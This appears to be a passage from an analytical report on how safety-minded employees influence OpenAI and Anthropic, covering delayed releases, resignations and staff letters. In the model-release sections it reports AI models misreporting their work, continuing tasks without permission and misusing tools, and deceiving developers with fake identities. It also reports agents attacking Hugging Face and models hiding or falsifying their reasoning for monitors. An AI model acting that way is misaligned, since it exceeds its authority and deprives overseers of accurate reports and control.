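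Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, it would have meant less than it sounds, because the amount was fixed at a fifth of the computing power the company had in 2023. If the company's total tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), the promised amount would fall to about 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two.

OpenAI does not seem to have kept this promise. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team's share of computing power never came close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike made a similar complaint publicly when he left that month. OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year and said it would spread safety work across its research groups instead.

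A safety researcher in a group whose main job is to ship a product has no separate budget and no leader whose only task is safety. Some companies do get better results by spreading specialists around, since a safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can influence it sooner. The team had produced some research and awarded outside grants, neither of which needed 20% of OpenAI's computing power. But the promise of that computing power drew attention to OpenAI as a place for ambitious safety work while it was hiring for such work. The company published no schedule for handing over the computing power, so applicants could not have known how much the team would get.

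The Mission Alignment team is a less important case. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, and disbanded it in February 2026, when it had six or seven people. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", and the other members moved to other teams. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, which is believable for such a small group. Nobody has shown that the team ever changed a decision about a model, so safety-minded staff probably lost little influence when it closed.

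### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because it was unusually good at hacking. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals had similar tools, and offered up to $100 million of free use. The research group Epoch AI later found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so the company's warning was not just publicity.

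Anthropic gave up sales of its best model for about two months. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic may have given up less than it seems, because it was short of chips that spring and might have struggled to serve such a large model to everyone, and because the companies that got early access were the kind of customers it most wanted.

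No published account shows that employees pressed for the restriction. Amodei and the other founders are safety-minded themselves, so they could have made the decision entirely on their own. That would still be a point in favour of having worried people run AI companies, but it would not show that the thousands of people they hired made any difference.

Other companies may have learned from the restriction. OpenAI's phased release of GPT-6 Astra five months later echoed it, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Amodei hopes for this sort of imitation, although OpenAI's framework already called for extra safeguards on such a model.

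### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave up more on 28 September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns during internal testing.

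Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest with users about what it had or had not done. Jain said it had also become more likely to continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

This is the clearest example of the process defenders describe. Staff ran tests, the model failed them, and the company gave up a finished product. The timing was also bad for business, because OpenAI was holding DevDay, its event for software developers, the next day. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

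The loss did not last long. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, only weeks after the planned date. An ordinary software company might have made the same decision, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions. Someone who didn't fear extinction could have run those tests and reported the same results.

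OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. As Condon reported, it had just halted the training of its latest models for the second time in three months. The first halt followed a cyberattack by its agents on the start-up Hugging Face, and the second came amid reports that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Lawmakers were demanding a slowdown. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, with the models cut off from the internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Jasper Jackson noted that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so a cancellation might have reassured them.

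OpenAI was less strict with GPT-6 Astra, which it was already selling. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The next day, OpenAI added a section to its safety report on the model, OpenAI (2026), about a new product, dots, which are "always-on agents" that run on GPT-6 Astra. Safety staff seem to have had more power to stop a launch than to withdraw a product that already had customers.

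### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. Amodei wrote that no accident had prompted the decision (reproduced on LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

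Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. It had given staff from outside organisations, including METR, access to its models similar to that of its employees. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

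Staff transfers may matter most. In recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Olson had found only about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies combined. Security engineers may not belong in that count, but the transfers are still large by comparison. Unlike new safety hires, they also take experienced people away from capabilities work.

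The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model of how AI might come to automate AI research to estimate how much time the six-week delay and the 14-day wait gained (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Two other researchers used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (Gould and Bostock 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Amodei wants the law to require the longer waits in the table.

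| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
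| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six weeks amount to a delay of 2 or 3 days because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments until January and use what they learn in the next model once pretraining starts. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Claude would be needed to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days if work stopped completely each time. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

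These figures are rough. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is a little too low, and Gould and Bostock's work is not an independent check, because they used the same model. Both estimates also leave out how Anthropic uses the time. If it spends the six weeks making its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been useful even if it puts off dangerous AI by only a day. But in September Amodei had argued for gaining "even an extra year or two", and 37 days is about a tenth of a year. Häggström called the 14-day promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it", and Amodei himself called it a small first step.

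The financial cost is uncertain too. Amodei described the delays as costly, and six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are only a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were volatile, so the delay may not have caused the rise. Some of the precautions also benefit shareholders, because they protect the weights, the company's main asset, from theft.

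One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. That is a reasonable argument for having safety-minded people inside the company, because outsiders can't check the training schedule.

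### Who pushed Anthropic to slow down?

There is some evidence that employees have changed what companies do. After Anthropic temporarily slowed some of its work in the summer, Fortune (2026) quoted a company post saying that some senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of AI. The company said it would explain within weeks how it meant to contribute, and Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared in September. The post shows that Anthropic was at least aware of its employees' views when it announced the change of direction.

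Plenty of pressure also came from outside. According to Johnson, the November announcement came within a month of midterm elections marked by a voter backlash against AI. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei was also asking Congress to require waiting periods and outside evaluators for every frontier AI company, a request that is more persuasive from a company already trying them.

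These influences are hard to separate because they worked through the same people. Many of the outside critics were former colleagues or friends of Anthropic's staff, and employees read the same news about rogue AI agents as everyone else. The record supports at most the conclusion that worried employees made it easier for Amodei to slow down, not that they made him do it. Steven Adler, co-founder of a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than companies deciding case by case. Under Anthropic's 2023 framework, a rule was at least supposed to determine when to pause, but executives themselves decided on the November 2026 pause and could end it in January.

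### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

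Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had already delayed pretraining for a recent model. So the Axios report cannot have caused the six-week delay, although the internal arguments it described may have contributed.

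We can't infer from anonymous sources what share of the staff holds these views, and people with strong fears are more likely to call a reporter. Still, two dozen is a lot of sources for one article, and it counts against the idea that working for an AI company stops people from worrying. It is less certain that these employees have much power. Those who wanted to stop training had not persuaded either company to do so, and Amodei wrote a week later that stopping was neither possible nor desirable.

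Some people at both companies were discussing a compromise that would keep the strongest models inside the company. This would protect the public from misuse, but the company could still use the models to build more powerful ones. Anthropic's spokesperson made the related point that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The compromise could also weaken the safety staff, who have had their most visible successes just before a launch, when a company has to publish test results and a failure would embarrass it with customers. If a model never goes on sale, they have no launch to delay, and their influence would depend on rules for its internal use. One such rule, Anthropic's 14-day wait, is still an experiment.

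## What do the departures of safety-minded staff show?

Several people who joined frontier AI companies to make AI safer have left, saying they could not do so there. Their accounts are some of the best evidence that the companies hire people who are worried about AI without acting on their concerns. They also support the case for joining, because former insiders get attention that few outside critics get. But the people who resign publicly are a small and unusually outspoken group.

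### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left within several months. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by that August. He thought people were giving up one by one rather than leaving as a group.

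The departures far exceed ordinary turnover. OpenAI's two-year retention rate of 67% implies that about 18% of staff leave each year, which would be about 5 people out of 30. But the count of departures is rough, because it came from a critic who had already left, and because OpenAI had just closed its Superalignment team and distributed the work among other staff, so it was debatable who still counted as safety staff.

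Jan Leike, who led that team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be "the best place in the world to do this research", and that he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities. Within two weeks he was at Anthropic, continuing the same research. Jeff Wu, from the same team, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also moved there that year. Schulman wanted to concentrate on alignment but said OpenAI had supported such work.

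Kokotajlo had hoped to change OpenAI from inside, and told Vox that he joined with "substantial hope" that it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to human-level AI. According to 虎嗅网's summary of his New York Magazine interview, he described leaders who were good at listening to everyone and saying they agreed, but who then did nothing. This is close to Selznick's formal co-optation, in which outsiders get formal positions but no power. Such agreement may also keep worried staff in their jobs longer than an open refusal would, because they can keep hoping for the promised change.

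After leaving, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that later modelled Anthropic's six-week delay.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024 on friendlier terms. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent of the industry, and he thought no company was ready for human-level AI. He then founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies' processes, tests and safeguards. Brundage told New York Magazine that companies shouldn't be allowed to mark their own homework, a sensible principle that is also an argument for his own organisation.

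### Paying for the right to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to ask departing staff to promise never to disparage the company and to keep that promise secret. It threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused, which could cost them a large part of their wealth.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept them in the end. After Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the promise. Fortune (2024) counted the agreements among several scandals that had damaged public trust in the company.

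Anthropic had asked for similar promises in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024, said the practice conflicted with the company's mission, and told people who had signed that they could speak about it.

These agreements make former employees' silence hard to interpret. Someone who left OpenAI in 2022 and never criticised it may have been happy there, or may have signed an agreement. The agreements also show how a company can weaken the outside community without changing anyone's mind, since a researcher who leaves but can't speak about the company can do little to help its critics.

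### The resignations of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and planned to study poetry. In his resignation letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI, and the phrase made headlines. He wrote that he had joined Anthropic to contribute to AI safety and had achieved what he wanted there, including developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism.

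*AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, published by Entrepreneur, quotes the one criticism in Sharma's letter that seems to apply to Anthropic. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He named no decision that had gone wrong, so readers cannot tell whether he was describing a serious failure or the ordinary compromises of work.

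In the same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in an essay for The New York Times. She had joined hoping to help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would cause, but concluded that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had come to answer. The immediate cause of her resignation was the company's plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. Her concern was manipulation rather than extinction, and CNN (2026) quotes her warning that the technology could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

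Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) grouped both resignations with others that week at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as "loud quitting", but the two xAI co-founders who left, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, did not complain about safety in their farewell messages. Press counts like this can therefore overstate how many people are leaving over catastrophic risk.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached far more people than any of these. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then, from May, at Anthropic. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of Coxon's posts within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation received.

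*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the posts. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt obliged to get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wanted American companies to agree on the pace of development, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

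Coxon described his change of mind in the New York Magazine interviews. At first the work felt much like any other mathematical research, and he was content to leave the philosophy and strategy to others. Then he began to fear the models he was about to train. Researchers still had to supply the ideas and supervise the AI closely, but he thought a coming generation of models might have equally good ideas and do research with hardly any human direction.

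A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year convinced Coxon to resign. He had assumed that all of society would be taking AI seriously by the time superintelligence was close, but some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had no plan beyond resigning and telling people why.

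Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios that employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too, so those shares are a poor explanation for what he did.

Coxon fits the claim that worried staff add to capabilities, since he strengthened models at two companies and came to regret it. It is less clear that warnings of catastrophe recruited him. He says he gave strategy little thought when he started at OpenAI, and he does not explain in his posts or the Axios interview why he moved to Anthropic. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have attracted him, but so may better pay or more interesting work.

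He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he feared that under pressure it would cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. His complaint was therefore mainly about where the race was heading, and a better safety team at Anthropic would not have resolved it.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was right about what the staff believed. He wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing everyone was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

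Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a similar statement in a personal capacity. He wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Working for a company had clearly not ended either man's fears. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. When the question specified humans losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. These numbers are rough, since a specific disaster can't be more likely than the general one that includes it, but Hubinger is at least as worried as the survey's typical respondent.

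Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and Coxon said that executives who sounded measured in the press were more frightened in private. If Marks and Coxon are right, the leaders have been understating their fears in public, which makes it less likely that they are using fear to recruit. But their public warnings could still attract worried researchers.

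Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", paddo reported, even as he published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The two agree about the danger but disagree about whether anyone can prevent the race. That is also a question of fact, though nobody can settle it yet, so paddo was nearly but not entirely right to conclude that they had never disagreed about the facts. Coxon thinks governments and companies could still coordinate, so he sees the danger as a reason to leave rather than to help the most careful company stay ahead.

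Hubinger and Marks could speak this frankly about ten weeks before Anthropic went public and keep their jobs. Critics can reply that tolerating such statements does the company little harm and makes it look honest. The Algorithmic Bridge predicted that people with these doubts would gradually leave, and that AI companies would try to keep them because their presence is good for business. It also claimed that most insiders agree with Coxon, but the four Anthropic and OpenAI employees it lists aren't enough to show that.

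### Leaving Anthropic for METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he mostly explains the move by what people outside the companies can't see. He wrote that an AI company could lose control of its systems, or its models could start to improve themselves very quickly, without the public knowing. Benton doubted that politicians would restrain AI while that was so, and wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

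In the essay, Benton called for rules requiring companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself, and to report accidents and near misses. The rules would set a minimum standard for safety frameworks and have independent assessors check that companies follow their frameworks. Benton also wanted legal protection for companies that agree to slow down together, since such an agreement could break competition law.

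Benton described former colleagues, including Hubinger, as people who were terrified of what they were building and wanted to do right by the world. They felt trapped because they believed less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Benton had come to doubt that Anthropic's care protected it very well, and thought it was partly luck that the company had avoided an accident as bad as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

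Benton took experience from Anthropic to METR, an independent evaluator, which is the move the outside community would most like to see from a trained safety researcher. It suggests that working at a company need not permanently remove a researcher from that community. However, one such move is little evidence of the overall flow, and METR would have had Benton's help sooner if Benton had never worked at Anthropic.

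### The people OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who then accused the company of punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. They also feared that it would retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI said that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information and was keeping the commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

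Both accounts could be partly true. Safety research often depends on outsiders seeing how a company's models behave, but the company also has real secrets to protect, so a manager can see a leak in a conversation that a researcher considers useful collaboration. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what information the three shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed people in other departments for similar conduct.

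OpenAI had given a similar reason in April 2024, when it fired Superalignment researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for human-level AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He had also annoyed managers by complaining to the board about weak security. Two disputes in two and a half years give OpenAI's remaining safety staff a reason to be careful about whom they talk to, though they do not prove that the company uses confidentiality to get rid of critics.

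Before joining OpenAI, Korbak did safety work at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni did the same at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. In July 2025, while still in those jobs, they led the writing of a paper urging companies to keep models' written reasoning readable. OpenAI thus drew two prominent researchers out of independent work, then dismissed them in a dispute that was partly about contact with outsiders.

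### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led work on the company's Preparedness Framework and been responsible for the safety reports on 12 frontier model releases, so he was unusually well placed to judge whether those procedures worked.

According to 虎嗅网, Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, finding the problems and then adding protections. This had helped the company grow, but he thought it unsuitable when a single failure could be enormous. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, where one person's mistake shouldn't be enough to cause a disaster. He and his colleagues hurried from one release to the next and had little time even to think about such large changes.

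OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Only days earlier, it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation disproves the claim that the company never stops a launch, but it doesn't address Robinson's main point, because cancelling a model after testing it still catches problems late.

Robinson's account is among the strongest evidence that safety staff can be busy and still have little influence. His reports gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. They may also have made the pace of releases, which he came to think was dangerous, look well managed.

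### Rivals and exits from the industry

People who leave OpenAI for a nonprofit may have lost faith in building frontier AI at all. Those who leave for Anthropic have lost faith in one company but still work in the industry, so counting both groups together exaggerates how much talent the industry is losing. The table shows where some of the best-known leavers went next.

| Person | Job | Main reason for leaving | Next step |
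|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment, OpenAI | Disagreed with leaders' priorities | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder and researcher, OpenAI | Wanted to focus on alignment | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher, OpenAI | Dismissed | Started an AI investment fund |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Lost trust in leaders | AI Futures Project |
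| Miles Brundage | Policy researcher, OpenAI | Wanted more independence | AVERI |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of Safeguards Research, Anthropic | Difficulty of acting on one's values | Planned to study poetry |
| Joe Benton | Safety researcher, Anthropic | Wanted to work on independent checks | METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | Opposed the race to superintelligence | No settled plan |

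In 2024, a researcher unhappy with OpenAI's attitude to safety could go to Anthropic, and many did. These moves gave OpenAI's closest competitor experienced staff but did not strengthen the safety community outside the companies. Aschenbrenner left the AI companies but has still invested in the AI boom through his fund, which has bought shares in businesses that supply them with chips and electricity.

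None of the people in the table who left Anthropic went to another frontier company. People who give up on the company with the best reputation for safety have nowhere obviously better to go within the industry. Wu and Coxon each left OpenAI, joined Anthropic, and then left Anthropic too. Eight people are too few to prove a trend, but these two careers suggest that moving to a more careful rival can postpone a decision about whether to work in the industry at all.

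If more people follow Benton and Brundage, safety-minded employees could gain something like the outside base of support that Selznick's farm interests had. Independent evaluators and auditors who know how the companies work could support these employees, provided that the companies or the law allow outsiders access.

### Who leaves loudly

Most employees who leave a company don't write about it. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and if they left at the rate implied by its 80% two-year retention, about 500 would go each year. Sharma, Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh are therefore a small sample. Reporters are also more likely to cover researchers who leave because they fear a catastrophe than those who leave for ordinary reasons.

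The eight people New York Magazine interviewed left in different years and for different reasons, and some objected to military work rather than to catastrophic risk. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research team, was mostly concerned about jobs. She thought debates about AI safety had long focused on either present harms such as bias or the distant possibility of extinction, and had neglected the economic shock in between. These are reasonable grounds for leaving an AI company, but they are not evidence that warnings of extinction drew anyone into one.

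Public resignations could also understate how many people are disillusioned. Coxon said that staying at a lab is one way to cope with feeling powerless, because people feel a little safer when they can watch the next model being trained. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher comparing departure to giving up a nationality, and asking who would protect him now. Someone who feels this way, and who also has a mortgage and unsold shares, might doubt the company for years without resigning. So resignations don't show whether most safety-minded staff are content, frightened or both. A survey of everyone who left the safety teams in a given year, and of those who stayed, would be much better evidence.

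### Were they co-opted?

Leike, Kokotajlo, Sharma, Hitzig and Zarkesh have all commented on why they joined. Each hoped to do useful research or to help a company handle AI responsibly, and none cited an executive's warning as the reason. This weakens the claim that such warnings directly draw researchers in. However, people rarely know exactly what formed their opinion of an employer, and a leader's warnings could have made those hopes seem realistic.

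The idea that departing staff later discovered they had been co-opted fits some of them well and others badly. Kokotajlo found that agreement led to nothing, Leike could not get computing power for his team, and Robinson lacked the time for the changes he thought essential. But Sharma thought he had achieved what he came for, Brundage mainly wanted more freedom, and Coxon had taken a job making models more capable without expecting to reform anything.

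Working inside AI companies gave Robinson and Kokotajlo knowledge that outside critics lacked, about how safety reports get written and what departing staff had to sign. Coxon revealed much less. Yudkowsky and others had been making Coxon's main arguments for many years. Having just given up a valuable job, Coxon added testimony that the people building AI believed those arguments. He could hardly have drawn 169 million views without his three years at OpenAI and Anthropic.

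It is hard to show what that attention changed. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down within days of the resignation, but Anthropic had already promised to explain its position, so Coxon may have affected the timing and tone more than the substance. Coxon did prompt others to speak. Benton had planned to write about leaving at some point and did so that week because of Coxon's posts, and Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon.

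Resigning does not undo the work someone has already done. OpenAI and Anthropic keep whatever Coxon taught them about pretraining and can use it in every later model. If Anthropic took four months to replace him (an invented figure), it lost four months of one researcher's work. So critics can welcome what former insiders say and still think it would have been better if those insiders had never joined. The critics would be wrong about Coxon only if his warning slowed AI more than his three years of research sped it up. A single researcher's contribution to pretraining is probably small, so even a modest effect on public opinion or the law might outweigh it.

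## What do employee letters show about staff independence?

At least three times since 2024, AI company staff have signed public letters asking for something their employers opposed. Safety-minded staff who had been fully co-opted would rarely do this, so the strongest version of the co-optation claim is wrong. But only a tiny fraction of the workforce signed those letters, and the two letters that attracted the largest shares of staff both had senior executives among their signers.

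| Date | What signers wanted | Signers | Share of staff | Employers' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Altman's return to OpenAI | More than 700 | About 95% | Executives in favour, board against |
| June 2024 | Protection for staff who warn about risks | 13 | Far below 1% | OpenAI said it already had channels for concerns |
| September 2024 | California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 | More than 100 | Below 1% | OpenAI, Google and Meta against, Anthropic mildly in favour |
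| February 2026 | Limits on military use of AI | Nearly 1,000 | Below 1% | OpenAI and Google in talks with the Pentagon |
| July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI development | 1,134 at launch | About 4% | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour |

### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. Two of the directors who lost their seats, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the safety community.

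The signers had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been about to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. Even Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter.

Critics can fairly call this co-optation, since people who had joined a lab controlled by a nonprofit helped remove the directors meant to restrain it. But the board never properly explained its decision and did not cite safety as the reason, so a worried employee could have signed to keep the company, including its safety teams, from falling apart. The episode shows that AI researchers have great power over their employer when nearly all of them threaten to leave, but none of the later letters included such a threat.

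### Three letters that employers did not want

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the "Right to Warn" letter. The Hill reported that they wanted companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns and for protection from retaliation.

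Six of the letter's 13 signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Most of the others had already left the companies, so the letter is better evidence of what people say after leaving than of what employees dare to say. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. The California law that has required safety frameworks since January 2026 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, though the letter was only one of many influences on it.

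More staff took a public position on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so their employees who signed were openly contradicting them. Anthropic's employees took less of a risk, because their company had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

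The letter about military AI came closer to challenging employers directly. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand people had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged Google and OpenAI to resist military pressure to loosen their limits on AI. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. Employees who signed were therefore asking their employer to give up business that a rival had lost.

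OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. It tightened the wording on surveillance within days, after criticism from staff and the public. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court brief. The signers had some effect on the terms, but much less than the roughly 4,000 Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen people resigned over Maven, and Google let the contract lapse.

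These protests show that many AI workers will criticise their employers in public. They are weaker evidence about safety-minded researchers, because someone can oppose autonomous weapons without fearing extinction.

### What the July 2026 letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for people to understand or control. It said competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Its signers asked Washington to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

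The letter asks for tools to prepare for a slowdown, not for a slowdown to start now. These tools might include ways for one country to check that another has really limited a training run. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it.

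Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considered the letter's mild wording close to the strongest that so many important people would sign, and thought the word "stop" would have lost many of them. Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, welcomed the letter but called it "a far cry from real candor". He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. If Mowshowitz is right, the number of signatures measures support for a fairly weak request, and we can't tell how many signers would have accepted Soares's version.

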